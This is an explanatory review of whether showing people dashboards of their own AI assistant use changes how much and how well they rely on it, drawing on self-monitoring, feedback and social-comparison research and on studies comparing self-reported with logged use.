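# Does showing people their AI use change how much they rely on it?

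## What usage displays show and what counts as over-reliance

A usage display is any report, dashboard or indicator that shows a person their own recorded use of a tool. Phones report screen time, energy suppliers send households reports on their consumption, and banks send alerts about balances. Some AI assistants now offer similar displays. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced a dashboard for Claude, and Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) called it AI's "screen-time moment". The hope is that people who can see how much they use an assistant, and for what, will use it more deliberately and stop relying on it where they should not. The number that is easiest to show is a poor measure of whether someone relies on AI too much, so tests of that hope need to consider carefully what the displays measure.

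### A month of use on a display

Suppose a project manager sends an AI assistant 400 messages in a month. Most are about work, such as spreadsheets, meeting notes and emails to suppliers. About 80 are personal. She asks, often late at night, about a job offer she has to answer and a sister who has stopped returning her calls.

Counting her messages and sorting them by hour takes only log data, the records a service makes automatically. These could show her that she used the assistant on 26 days and sent a quarter of her messages after ten in the evening. Identifying topics and kinds of request is harder, because a person or a program has to read the messages. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this. Fifty-two people uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, and a language model labelled each message. The tool then showed each person five screens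 of charts on what they asked about, how that had changed, and how often they had wanted the assistant to "tell me what to think or do" rather than "help me work it out myself". The charts came with example prompts from the person's own history.

That last distinction runs through four kinds of personal request, illustrated here with questions the project manager might ask:

| What she is trying to do | Asking for the verdict | Asking for help in reaching one |
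|---|---|---|
| Understand herself or someone else | Is my sister angry with me? | What are some ways to read this message? |
| Judge what is fair or proper | Was I wrong to miss her party? | How might different people see it? |
| Choose what to do | Should I take the job? | What options do I have for answering the offer? |
| Say something to someone | Write my sister an apology. | Here is my apology; make it shorter. |

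Sorting messages this way involves judgement. Two people labelled a sample by hand, using these eight categories and a ninth for everything else. Each agreed with the model on a little under three quarters of the messages, and they agreed with each other about as often.

The choice of denominator also matters. If 50 of the manager's 80 personal questions were requests for a verdict, a display could accurately report them as five in eight of her personal questions or one in eight of all her messages. In the histories that Cheng and colleagues analysed, which run from December 2022 to August 2026, the choice changes the trend. Requests for a verdict more than doubled in number annually and rose each year as a share of each person's personal questions, but their share of all messages stayed flat. A designer with those data could alarm or reassure people using accurate figures.

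Displays also differ in when people see them. A retrospective report summarises a past period, such as the manager's month. An in-the-moment prompt, such as a live meter or a reminder to take a break after 40 minutes, appears during use. Anthropic's dashboard offers both summaries covering up to a year and optional break reminders. A report can reveal a pattern across several evenings, such as the late-night questions about the sister, but only after the manager has had those conversations. A reminder appears while she can still stop, but if it runs on a timer, it will interrupt a useful hour with a spreadsheet as readily as an hour without progress.

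### Reliance and over-reliance

Reliance here means acting on AI output, or handing AI a task or a judgement. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. People can also use AI without relying on it. If the manager asks whether to take the job, reads the answer and ignores it, the log shows a request for a decision, but she has not relied on the assistant for one.

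Over-reliance usually means accepting AI output that is wrong. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) reviewed about 60 papers on it in *Overreliance on AI*. A Microsoft guidance page of the same title also uses this definition and refers to users who accept "incorrect or incomplete AI outputs". The opposite failure, under-reliance, means rejecting output that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add inappropriate delegation to the definition of over-reliance. They also distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting AI for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A monthly report is more likely to reveal overdependence than a single instance of over-reliance.

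An experimenter has to know which answers are wrong to test for over-reliance in the usual sense. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in an assistant's answers. Their 77 participants used the assistant to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, and the researchers scored how far these errors carried over into the finished work.

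Most experiments use a different procedure. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered a question alone, then saw the AI's advice, then answered again. The initial answer shows whether someone who agrees with a wrong assistant already held the same mistaken view or dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. An older scoring method counts both cases as over-reliance, while a newer one, from 2023, counts only the second. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with AI advice and nothing at stake answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have led to some wrong answers on questions people would otherwise have got right. When the experimenters rewarded accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often.

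An ordinary usage display shows almost none of this. The manager's chat history does not include the answer she would have given on her own or mark which replies were false. It also lacks most of the signs that Liu and colleagues found in their more over-reliant participants, who skipped the task instructions and pasted whole sections with little editing, because those things happen largely outside the chat window.

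A tally of conversations doesn't show people whether the assistant's answers were correct, and they are unlikely to learn this from experience alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people talk through five reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

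### Questions that have no right answer

The usual test works in principle for the manager's spreadsheet formulas, since a formula is right or wrong. It doesn't work for the job offer, because whether she should move depends on what she values and on how two possible futures would turn out, so there is no correct answer to check the assistant's advice against. Researchers have proposed several replacements for the test.

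Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance on AI by its outcomes rather than by the AI's outputs. They would check whether the person got what they wanted and whether their well-being is intact. They note that the outcomes of advice may take days or weeks to emerge. This approach is sensible for a trip plan but weaker for a decision to change jobs, because a well-made decision can turn out badly and nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had stayed.

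*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. On this account, deferring to the assistant is harmful only if it leads to one of these outcomes. The study found that severe risks of this kind were rare in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but some users had sent messages the assistant drafted and regretted it afterwards ("it wasn't me"). Transcripts seldom show a person's values or what they did next, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm. Users' ratings don't fill this gap, because people gave a thumbs-up to the conversations flagged as risky more often than to conversations in general.

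A third standard depends on the user's own judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guidelines for its model, describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case handing over the work is fine. Over-reliance in this broader sense means giving AI work or judgement that one would, on reflection, keep. Two people with identical usage logs can therefore differ in whether they are over-relying.

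The broader sense of over-reliance suits usage displays because they give people something to reflect on. After seeing their reports, 23 of the 52 participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. But a report can also influence how people judge their use. The label "Tell me what to think" is unflattering, and one participant reported feeling "a little gross" on seeing the result. The researchers had tried to limit this influence by asking beforehand only about the benefits of AI use and never suggesting harms.

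### Why less use is not less over-reliance

Displays mostly show amounts, and a fall in use does not necessarily mean a fall in over-reliance. The manager's 400 messages a month come to about 100 a week. Suppose each brings one answer, she accepts them all, and 10 are wrong. After seeing a display, she cuts her use by a fifth across the board. She now accepts 80 answers, of which 8 are wrong. She still accepts every wrong answer she receives, and she has given up 18 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones.

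She might have responded differently:

| Her week | Answers requested | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the display | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| Cuts evenly by a fifth | 80 | 72 | 8 | 100% |
| Drops 20 questions of a kind the assistant handles badly (12 right, 8 wrong) | 80 | 78 | 2 | 100% |
| Asks as before, but checks and rejects 6 wrong answers | 100 | 90 | 4 | 40% |

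The even cut and the selective cut look the same on a usage count. The count also shows no change in the last row, where over-reliance in the usual sense falls by more than half. The number of wrong answers a person accepts is *N* × *e* × *a*, where *N* is the number of answers requested (the only part a usage count measures), *e* is the share of those answers that are wrong, and *a* is the share of wrong answers the person accepts.

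The even cut may leave her worse off, because she still has to answer the 20 questions she no longer asks the AI. If she gets 6 of them wrong on her own, her mistakes for the week rise from 10 to 14.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. It separates reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the manager and the assistant disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 14 and she is right on 6. A perfect judge would side with the assistant 14 times and score 20. If she also sides with it 14 times but picks the occasions at random, her expected score is 11.6 (70% of 14 plus 30% of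 6). Her reliance loss is zero, but she still does worse than if she had followed the assistant every time and scored 14.

Real attempts to curb over-reliance run into the same difficulty. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people a mix of good and bad advice from a language model. In one version the advice left out the final answer, so people had to work out the last step themselves. When the task was to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans a jar held, this cut the share who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People became warier of the advice in general, but not reliably better at telling good from bad. A plain reminder to verify the advice avoided this trade-off on logic questions from the US law school admission test, where it lowered the use of bad advice from 56% to 44%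 without reducing the use of good advice.

### What the evidence has to keep apart

A display could therefore change three things, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. Awareness is what the manager knows about her own use, for instance that a quarter of it happens after ten at night. The amount of use is how many messages she sends, for instance 320 next month instead of 400. The quality of her reliance is whether she catches more of the wrong answers and keeps for herself the decisions she would want to keep. Cheng and colleagues have good evidence on awareness. Of their 52 participants, 35 expressed surprise at their reports, including one who had expected heavy use, "but not 66% of the time!" Nineteen said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts. The researchers did not follow up on what participants did afterwards, so the study does not show whether the amount of use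 or the quality of reliance changed.

Measuring people's AI use may itself change it, whether or not they see a display. The manager's month of use has to be recorded before it can be shown to her, and if she is in a study, she usually knows that researchers are looking. People sometimes change what they do because someone is measuring, questioning or observing them, an effect known as reactivity. If that happens here, a drop in her use after she joins a study may have nothing to do with the display, and the month that researchers record may differ from the one she would otherwise have had.

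## How seeing one's own behaviour might change it

A monthly report on AI use doesn't change how quick or convenient the assistant is. If the project manager sends fewer messages after reading hers, it must be because the report changed what she knows, what she thinks about while using the assistant, or what she compares herself with. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms of this kind. Several can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions about who will change, in which direction and for how long. Three of them could also cause people to use the assistant more after seeing a display of their use.

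### Goals, beliefs, costs and other people

Much research on self-monitoring, the regular checking of one's own behaviour, starts from Carver and Scheier's *Control theory* (1982), which treats a person pursuing a goal as a feedback loop, much like a thermostat. Suppose the manager wants to make no more than 10 personal requests a week. She counts her requests, compares the total with 10, holds back if it is higher, and then checks again. A display helps with the counting, which people otherwise do from memory or not at all. On this account, only people who have a goal and are missing it will change, and they will keep adjusting towards it for as long as they keep checking. If her employer has told her to use the assistant more, the same loop will increase her use.

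Seeing good progress can also reduce people's effort. A later statement of the theory, *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, predicts that people who feel good about their progress will start "coasting", or putting less effort into the goal. If the manager sees that she made only six personal requests last week, she may stop watching herself.

A display can also correct a false belief. The estimation gap is the difference between how much people think they use something and how much the logs show they use it. If the manager thinks she sends a tenth of her messages after ten at night, and the true share is a quarter, she has been deciding how to spend her evenings based on a wrong figure. Seeing the true figure gives people who underestimated their use a new reason to cut back, but those who overestimated it have a reason to relax, and their use may rise. Such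 a rise is one form of the boomerang effect, in which people who learn that they do less of something than they thought, or less than others do, start to do more of it. People who guessed right have nothing to correct. One look may be enough, because people learn little from a second report with the same figure, and the change should last as long as the corrected belief does.

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier trial in which researchers asked some participants to track their sun exposure with an ultraviolet meter. These participants spent more time in the sun than those without a meter, protected themselves less and got more sunburn. The readings may have reassured them in the same way, perhaps because they were lower than the participants had feared.

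People sometimes know that a habit has a drawback but do not think of it when deciding whether to continue. The manager knows that chatting until midnight leaves her tired, but at eleven o'clock she is thinking about her sister. A display could remind her of the tiredness before she types the next message. Because this does not depend on correcting a false belief, it could affect even people who estimate their use accurately. It can only reduce use, and only among people who see a drawback in it. A count of 400 messages may not remind the manager of any drawback. The effect should fade as her attention moves elsewhere, so a reminder at eleven at night should work better than a monthly report. Repeating the reminder will help until she gets used to it and stops reading it.

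Harkin and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment in which women on a diet tasted chocolates and could eat as many as they needed to judge them. Some left the wrappers on the table, while others dropped them into a wastebasket already half full of wrappers. The women with the wrappers in front of them ate fewer chocolates. Harkin and colleagues think the wrappers made it easier to keep count, but they also served as a reminder, so the experiment fits the forgotten-cost explanation equally well.

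Social comparison feedback shows people how their behaviour compares with that of similar people, which gives a standard to those who have none of their own. The manager sees that she sends 400 messages a month while people in similar jobs send 250, and she reacts to the difference. If people move towards the average, heavy users will cut back and light users will do more, for as long as they keep seeing the group's figure and care about it. Much depends on how they interpret that figure. People on a diet see eating more than others as bad, but in an office where everyone is trying to master AI, a worker who learns that her colleagues send twice as many messages may decide that she has fallen behind.

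### When opposite effects cancel out

A simple model can illustrate how a display affects people who have the same goal but different false beliefs about their use. Suppose a person believes she makes *B* requests a week and her goal is *G*. If *B* is above *G*, she cuts her weekly requests by 30% of the difference, or 0.3 × (*B* − *G*). Otherwise, she cuts nothing. The 30% is invented for illustration. A display replaces *B* with *U*, the number of requests she actually makes.

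Ana and Ben both want to make 20 requests a week. Ana thinks she makes 22 but actually makes 35. Ben thinks he makes 40 but actually makes 30.

| | Actual use | Believed use | Cut without a display | Cut with a display | What the display changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35 | 22 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 fewer requests |
| Ben | 30 | 40 | 6 | 3 | 3 more requests |

Ana thinks she is almost down to her limit, so without a display she barely tries to cut back. Ben thinks he is at double his limit and makes a real effort, but he halves that effort once he sees the true figure. In a trial with equal numbers of Anas and Bens, the display would lower average use by 0.45 requests a week, from 29.2 to 28.75. With 10 Anas for every 13 Bens, the average effect would be zero. The researchers might then conclude that the display had no effect, even though it changed every participant's behaviour.

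Subtracting one cut from the other gives the effect of the display, 0.3 × (*U* − *B*), provided that both numbers are above the goal. The goal cancels out, so how much the display changes Ana's use depends only on how far she had misjudged it. Someone who makes 35 requests and already knows that number will cut 4.5 with or without a display. Researchers can therefore learn much more from a trial if participants estimate their use beforehand and results are reported separately for underestimators and overestimators.

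The result changes again over several weeks. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to keep their use at 20, but Ana always counts 13 too few and Ben always counts 10 too many. Without a display, Ana cuts back until she believes she has reached 20, when her actual use is 33, and Ben stops at 10. With a weekly display, both move towards 20, and the remaining gap halves about every two weeks. Average use ends up at 20 with the display and 21.5 without it. The difference is small because Ben's rise of 10 offsets most of Ana's fall of 13. Ben's rise is a boomerang effect, but the display has still helped him, because he had been using AI less than he wanted.

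Seeing her AI use only once changes Ana's behaviour much less. She drops from 35 requests a week to 30.5, then undercounts by 13 again, so she believes she is at 17.5 and stops trying to cut down. She would have drifted down to 33 anyway, so in the long run she makes 2.5 fewer requests a week than if she had never looked.

The model leaves out drawbacks that people have forgotten and the influence of other people, and a person without a goal never changes their behaviour in it. It also covers only how much people use AI, not how well they rely on it.

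### What the pooled trials found

Harkin and colleagues combined 138 trials with 19,951 participants. Each trial randomly assigned adults either to a programme that got them to monitor their progress towards a goal, for instance by weighing themselves or wearing a pedometer, or to a comparison group that monitored less or not at all. The programmes increased how often people monitored by 1.98 standard deviations, and their progress towards their goals by 0.40. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another; by convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.) If results follow a bell curve, the average person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

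The true effect may be smaller, because trials that find no effect are less likely to be published. When Harkin and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate and add the missing results, the effect fell to 0.19. They argue that this method can overcorrect when trials differ as widely as these do. The 70 trials with a reasonable number of participants gave an effect of 0.33, which suggests that monitoring helps, though probably by less than the main estimate indicates.

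Self-monitoring had a much larger effect when someone else saw the results. The effect was 0.55 when people monitored themselves in public, as at a weigh-in during a weight-loss class, and 0.47 when they did so in private but reported the results to someone. It was 0.19, before any correction for missing trials, when they kept the results to themselves. People may work harder when they feel accountable, or they may want to please the researchers. A usage display that only its user sees most resembles the trials where people kept the results to themselves, which had the weakest effects.

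Monitoring also had a larger effect when people recorded the results (0.43) than when they did not (0.29). Harkin and colleagues suggest that a written figure is harder to forget or dismiss, and that writing it down may strengthen people's commitment. An AI company's log gives users the figure without their having to write it down, so it may bring only part of the benefit. These comparisons need some caution because they are between different trials. A programme that made people hand in a diary may have supported them better in other ways.

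The effect also depended on what people monitored. When they monitored a behaviour, such as snacking, the behaviour changed a good deal (0.79, from 17 trials), but outcomes such as weight did not change reliably (0.14, from 8 trials). When they monitored the outcome, it improved (0.62, from 30 trials), but the particular behaviour that the researchers measured did not change reliably (0.17, from 4 trials). Harkin and colleagues reason that people can reach an outcome by several routes, so monitoring one of them does not determine the outcome. By analogy, showing people a count of their messages is more likely to change how many they send than how many wrong answers they accept.

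All but one of the 138 trials were about health, including 50 about weight. The exception was about how people spend their time. The effects were largest for people managing depression (0.66) or blood pressure (0.63), and nearly as large for physical activity (0.59). They were smaller for weight (0.30) and diet (0.23), the goals most like cutting down on an assistant, because they usually require people to resist something convenient and pleasant. A newer review of phone apps for people watching their blood pressure, *The Association Between Smartphone App–Based Self-monitoring of Hypertension-Related Behaviors* (2022), found an effect of 0.44 on eating salty food, from four studies with 382 people. But urine tests, which do not depend on what people say they ate, showed no clear fall in salt. For alcohol, the effect of self-monitoring was very small and could have been chance.

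*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) collected 607 effects of telling people how well they were doing at a task. On average, feedback improved performance, with an effect size of 0.41, almost the same as in the trials of goal monitoring. But in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. Sampling error could not explain this, and neither could whether people were told they had succeeded or failed. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi wrote that they had found no evidence that these two kinds of feedback differ in their average effects.

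This is a reason to doubt that an alarming number will do more good than a pleasant one. It doesn't contradict the story of Ana and Ben, because whether people are failing is a different question from whether the news surprises them. Ben learns that he is over his limit, but the news is better than he expected, so he eases off. The 607 effects do show that a respectable average can include a great deal of harm. However, they concern how well people perform tasks, so they are no basis for estimating how many users a display of AI use would harm.

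The best recent evidence on social comparison is *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison* (Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 79 trials with more than 1.3 million participants. Compared with doing nothing, social comparison changed behaviour in the intended direction in the short term, with an effect size of 0.17 across 37 trials. In the 13 of these trials with later data, the effect size was 0.10 after an average of about six months. Most of the programmes combined social comparison with something else, most often repeated feedback on the person's own behaviour, so these figures roughly indicate what a display with both kinds of information might achieve.

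Hoppen and colleagues provide partial evidence on what a comparison with others would add for a company that already shows people their own use. Across all their trials that gave the control group some other treatment, that treatment was most often feedback on the person's own behaviour. In the 14 of these trials that aimed to reduce an unwanted behaviour, social comparison had an additional effect of 0.11. This fell to 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, once they allowed for missing trials.

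Other researchers think even this is generous. Bartoš and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison*, re-analysed the same data with a different correction for unpublished results. The overall effect disappeared, and they concluded that the data give moderate evidence against one. Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*, accept that publication bias is a serious threat but disagree that the other method is better than theirs, and object to how their critics applied it. Both sides' figures leave little room for a large extra effect on behaviour that people want to reduce, so the dispute matters less for a usage display than it might seem.

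The University of Gothenburg's *Social comparisons better than knowledge in climate change mitigation interventions* describes a review that drew on more than 400 studies of attempts to make people's behaviour more climate-friendly. Every type of intervention had a relatively small effect, though examples of what others do and financial incentives worked better than facts and knowledge.

### Looking away and losing the pleasure

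All four mechanisms need people to look at the display, and many people would rather not look. Webb, Chang and Benn (2013), in *'The Ostrich Problem'*, collected evidence that people often deliberately avoid information about their progress, or reject it when they get it. People with diabetes put off checking their blood glucose, and few people keep track of their bank balance, their household's energy use or what they eat. Webb told Medical Xpress (2013) that not looking may let people avoid the bad feelings that come with an accurate view of how they are doing.

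In a follow-up, *Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?*, Chang, Webb and Benn (2017) asked people why they did not monitor their progress towards their own goals. Some of the reasons people endorsed most strongly were that the information would require them to change their beliefs or do something they didn't want to do. Other reasons they gave were that their progress was poor and that thinking about the goal made them feel bad.

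Someone who makes 35 requests a week, knows it and feels bad about it will probably avoid a display, even though she is one of the people who most need it. She would learn nothing new, but it might remind her of a drawback at a useful moment. It's less clear that those who most need a display will avoid it when they have false beliefs about their use, because they decide whether to look based on what they expect to see. Ben, who overestimates his use at 40, has more reason to stay away than Ana, who underestimates hers at 22. If people like Ben avoid the display and people like Ana open it, those who look will mostly get an unpleasant surprise and cut back, while those who would have been reassured will never find out that they use AI less than they thought.

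People may also reject what they see. The manager might decide that her late-night messages don't count because that month was unusual, or that the software has put her questions in the wrong category. She would sometimes be right about the categories, given how often the human labellers in the study by Cheng and colleagues disagreed with the model.

Measurement can have another drawback, even for people who are happy to look. Jordan Etkin of Duke University ran six experiments in which people coloured, read or walked, with or without a measure of how much they had done. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, published by Duke's own Fuqua School of Business, reports that people who saw the measure could do more of the activity but enjoy it less, and that they did less once the tracking stopped. In one experiment, described in Coglode's *Measurement Paradox*, 95 students spent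 a day walking at leisure. Some could choose to wear a pedometer. The others wore a sealed one, so Etkin could count their steps but they couldn't see the number.

Etkin's explanation, which Augustin quotes in *Consequences of Measuring*, is that measuring an enjoyable activity draws attention to output and so makes it feel more like work. If so, someone who invents stories with an assistant for fun might write more while a counter is running, then lose interest when it is removed. None of the four mechanisms predicts this. The effect should be small for the manager, whose spreadsheets are already work.

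The experiments also show that the effect of seeing a number depends heavily on the goal people bring to it. Nobody had asked Etkin's participants to walk or colour less, and they seem to have treated the count as a score to raise. Some users could do the same with a display that reports 400 messages without explaining what the number is for.

### From a trial to a dashboard opened once

The pooled effect of 0.40 that Harkin and colleagues found comes from trials run under conditions that an AI dashboard rarely reproduces. Most participants already had a goal, such as losing weight or controlling their asthma, and had agreed to take part in a programme to help them reach it. A person who taps on a notification about last month's AI use may have no goal. Many programmes also helped people set a target, plan how to meet it or get immediate feedback, and these programmes had larger effects.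 Participants also usually knew they were in a programme that was supposed to work. The effects were smaller in trials where neither they nor the researchers knew who was in which group.

The amount of monitoring differs even more. The programmes raised it by almost two standard deviations, a very large increase, and this produced a small-to-medium change in results. The length of a programme made no difference to its effect, but even a short programme could involve repeated checking, such as daily weighing, so this doesn't show that looking once works as well as looking many times.

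Even people who sign up for a programme often neglect to monitor their own behaviour. *Implementation and engagement of the SMART Work & Life sitting reduction intervention* (2023) examined a trial that tried to get office workers to sit less. Most participants (81%) completed an online education session, but few used the tools for monitoring their own sitting and prompting themselves to stand. Those in the most engaged groups cut their sitting by about 10 minutes more than those in a wider set that included less engaged groups. Engagement was not randomly assigned, though, so keen participants might have changed more anyway. A new desk seems to have made more difference than engagement, since participants who also got one cut their sitting much more, even at lower levels of engagement, than the most engaged participants without one.

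The people who look at a dashboard are also a particular group. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) found that people prefer to track behaviours they consider important, within their control and not too private. Their surveys, experiments and field data included 8,101 observations in all. The manager might consider her questions about a job offer important and within her control but too private to track, so she may be least willing to open the part of the display that shows her most personal use.

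Low take-up reduces the average effect across all users. Suppose a company offers a display to 1,000 people, 100 of them open it, and each of those 100, like Ana, makes 3.9 fewer requests a week as a result. Average use across the 1,000 falls by 0.39 requests a week. Comparing the 100 with the other 900 may overstate the effect, because people who choose to open a usage report may already have decided to cut back. The company would get a better estimate by offering the display to a random half of its users and comparing everyone in that half, whether or not they opened it, with everyone in the other half.

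Of the mechanisms above, correcting a false belief is the most likely to have a lasting effect after a single visit. Goal monitoring needs repeated checks, and a reminder of a drawback wears off, but someone can remember for months that she sends a quarter of her messages late at night. *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps* (Epstein, Caraway and colleagues, 2016) examined how self-tracking tools continued to influence people who had given them up. Most participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues were surprised by their reports, which suggests that many people have false beliefs to correct. Whether they act on the correction is less certain. Some of those participants intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but Harkin and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in people's intentions produced only small-to-medium changes in their behaviour.

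## Do people know how much they use AI?

Showing people their AI use can correct their beliefs about it only if those beliefs are wrong. The project manager could be wrong about how often she uses the assistant, what she uses it for, or how much time it saves her. Researchers have found errors of each kind, but a count of messages would correct only some of them, and probably not the ones that matter most for over-reliance.

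### Estimates of past use

The most direct test is to compare how much people say they use AI with records of their use. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley of the University of California, Davis, and three colleagues collected up to 90 days of Google Chrome history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites made up about 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's. The researchers also asked the members of the public how often they used AI, and their answers correlated only moderately with their browsing histories.

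Some of the mismatch may come from the browsing histories, which didn't include phone apps or other browsers. Someone who used ChatGPT mostly on a phone and reported it accurately would appear to have exaggerated. A moderate correlation also doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate their use. If everyone reported exactly half of their real use, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone had underreported.

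*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 people's survey answers with 24 chat histories exported from ChatGPT, which don't depend on the browser. The survey answers came to about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories. The two sources overlapped on the number of sessions on a typical day and the minutes per session, and were similar on the times of day people used ChatGPT. To protect privacy, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their history, so the averages could match even if many people were far off, with some guessing too high and others too low.

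Research on phones and social media suggests that people commonly misjudge how much they use them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies, with 52,007 participants, that had both self-reports and logs of digital media use. The correlation between the two was 0.38, which means that people's reports accounted for about 14% of the differences in their logged use. In 49 comparisons of averages, three of the average reports came within 5% of the logs, 23 were too high and 23 were too low. Parry and colleagues point out that people struggle to recall things they do often, in short bursts and alongside other activities. Many people use AI assistants at work in this way.

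Newer studies have found similar results. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* (Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 103 people said they used TikTok with the data files they had requested from the company. The correlations were higher, from 0.47 to 0.65 depending on the measure, but the same answer could cover very different amounts of use. Of two people who both said they used TikTok "sometimes", one had received 99 videos in a month and the other 19,526.

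The direction of the error varies too. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes a day on four social media platforms, while their logs recorded 102. But *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, which logged 495 adolescents' phone use for three weeks, found no significant difference between the logs and their reports just afterwards, though their reports about the past year did differ. A recent, short period may be easier to remember, or the adolescents may have paid more attention because they knew an app was recording them.

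Many people probably misjudge how much they use AI, but nobody has shown that most of them underestimate it. Phone research doesn't support a company's expectation that most users will be unpleasantly surprised when it shows them their AI use.

### Turning to AI for small tasks

People may also misjudge how readily they turn to AI when it is available. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this in three studies with 2,691 participants in total. They wrote 24 tasks, each of which a person can finish alone in under five minutes. Half were easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming another word for "enjoy". The rest were harder versions, such as adding seven numbers or finding five other words for "enjoy".

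In the first study, 498 American adults each did four tasks on a page with an optional chatbot below the answer box. The researchers counted even a single prompt as AI use. A separate sample read descriptions of the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI.

| Tasks | Share for which people said they would prefer AI | Share for which people used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 47% |
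| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |

The gap was widest for easy tasks. For five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of people said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% used it, with the highest rate for finding another word for "enjoy". About a fifth of participants never used the chatbot and slightly fewer used it every time. When the researchers left out both groups, the overall gap remained, but it was no longer clearly larger for easy tasks than for harder ones.

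Yu and colleagues used separate samples because someone who has just said she would add two numbers herself may then do so to be consistent. As a result, the study can't show how wrong any individual was. Suppose 100 people face one task each, and 33 say they would use AI but 47 do. If all 33 are among the 47, only 14 people have misjudged themselves. If none of the 33 use AI and 47 others do, 80 have misjudged themselves. The study's averages are compatible with both cases and with anything in between.

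The "prediction" was also a stated preference. A person may prefer to do sums herself and still know that she will use a chatbot if one is open. A usage display would correct people's beliefs about how much they have used AI, but nobody in the study estimated their own past use. The result is therefore weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the two percentages suggest.

These results may be better evidence of over-reliance in the broader sense. As a group, participants gave the chatbot tasks that similar people said they would rather do alone. But the participants were paid to work through someone else's questions online, and they may have cared little whether they or the chatbot answered them.

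### What people use it for

The two groups in Voncken's thesis agreed fairly well on how much people used ChatGPT but not on how they used it. The share of people whose typical prompt was a paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the exported histories, where one-line prompts were much more common. The typical survey answer listed two kinds of task, compared with four in the typical history. The survey answers most often lacked coding and translation. The wording of the question may explain part of this difference, since people asked for their main uses may leave out others.

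Cheng and colleagues compared each person's answers with that person's own history and found that people particularly under-reported asking AI for verdicts. When a request of this kind was among someone's three most common uses, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Some people may have forgotten these requests, and others may have been reluctant to admit to them. Showing people their AI use can remind only those who forgot.

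Programmers also seem to overlook changes in how they work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant built into their programming software. The AI users wrote more code, deleted much more of it and switched between tasks more often. In a survey for the same paper, 62 developers who used AI reported being more productive but noticed little other change. As with the Delft comparison, the logs and the survey answers came from different groups. The survey group was also small and probably unusual, because the researchers received only 67 replies to 1,231 invitations.

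### How much it helps

The second study by Yu and colleagues tested whether people know how much time AI saves them on small tasks. One sample predicted how long each task would take alone and with help. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,001 people, including 307 from the first sample, to work alone or with the chatbot, and timed them. People predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance.

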